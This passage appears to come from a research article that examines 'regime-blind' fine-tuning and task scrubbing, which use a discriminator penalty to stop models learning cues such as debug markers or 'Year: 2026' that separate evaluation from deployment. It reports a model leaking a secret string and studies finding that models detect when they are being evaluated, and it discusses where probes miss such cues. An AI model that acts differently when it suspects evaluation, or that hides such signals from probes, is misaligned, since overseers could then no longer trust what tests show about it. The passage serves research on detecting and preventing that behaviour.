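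The training pairs listed for the leak give a harmless answer with and without the debug marker, so they don't explain how the model learned the secret string. Ordinary training on these pairs also already discourages revealing it. However, a comparison model trained without the penalty still leaked the string, which suggests that the penalty contributed.

The paper's "probe" is the discriminator that was trained alongside the model. As with the tweets, a newly trained probe might still find information that this discriminator missed. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that a probe's failure does not prove the information was erased, and says the method makes regime-dependent behaviour harder to learn.

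It also matters which token the discriminator reads. The training strings include the answers, so if it reads the last token of each string, it receives the model's state after the answer. It could then detect "flat" or "sphere" instead of the user's description, and the penalty might not act on the features the model used to choose the answer.

### Cues without a label

Task scrubbing penalises some cues that nobody has named. Its labels identify the tasks, so the discriminator can use any visual difference between them, such as the cup's colour or the towel, without a separate label for each. But it does not penalise a cue that is the same for both tasks. If the target always lies near the edge of the table, a robot could learn to move towards the edge whatever the instruction, as the CoinRun agent learned to go right. Gerigk and colleagues tested only pairs of tasks. The crossed test can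 reveal a shortcut only if the researcher thinks to vary the cue.

Santos-Grueiro calls regime-blind fine-tuning "trigger-agnostic" because it hides the regime itself instead of a particular cue. The experiments do not test this, because each model was trained and tested with the same labelled cue. A model that learned to ignore "Year: 2026" might still respond to a news story from that year.

Real models may use many such cues. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that linear probes could detect signs of evaluation awareness in all six open models tested. The best probe for each model scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one model family, the signal was present before fine-tuning and grew stronger during supervised fine-tuning.

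*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) reports that smaller models detect evaluation from the format of the prompt, while larger ones often reason about its content. A discriminator trained on prompts that differ only in format would therefore put little pressure on a larger model's features to hide what the model infers from content. Training the discriminator on many varied prompts labelled as evaluation or deployment would cover more cues, but only those present in the prompts. To test whether a format-based penalty misses content cues, researchers could train a model with that penalty, then measure its behaviour and the accuracy of a newly trained probe on prompts that reveal the evaluation only through their content.
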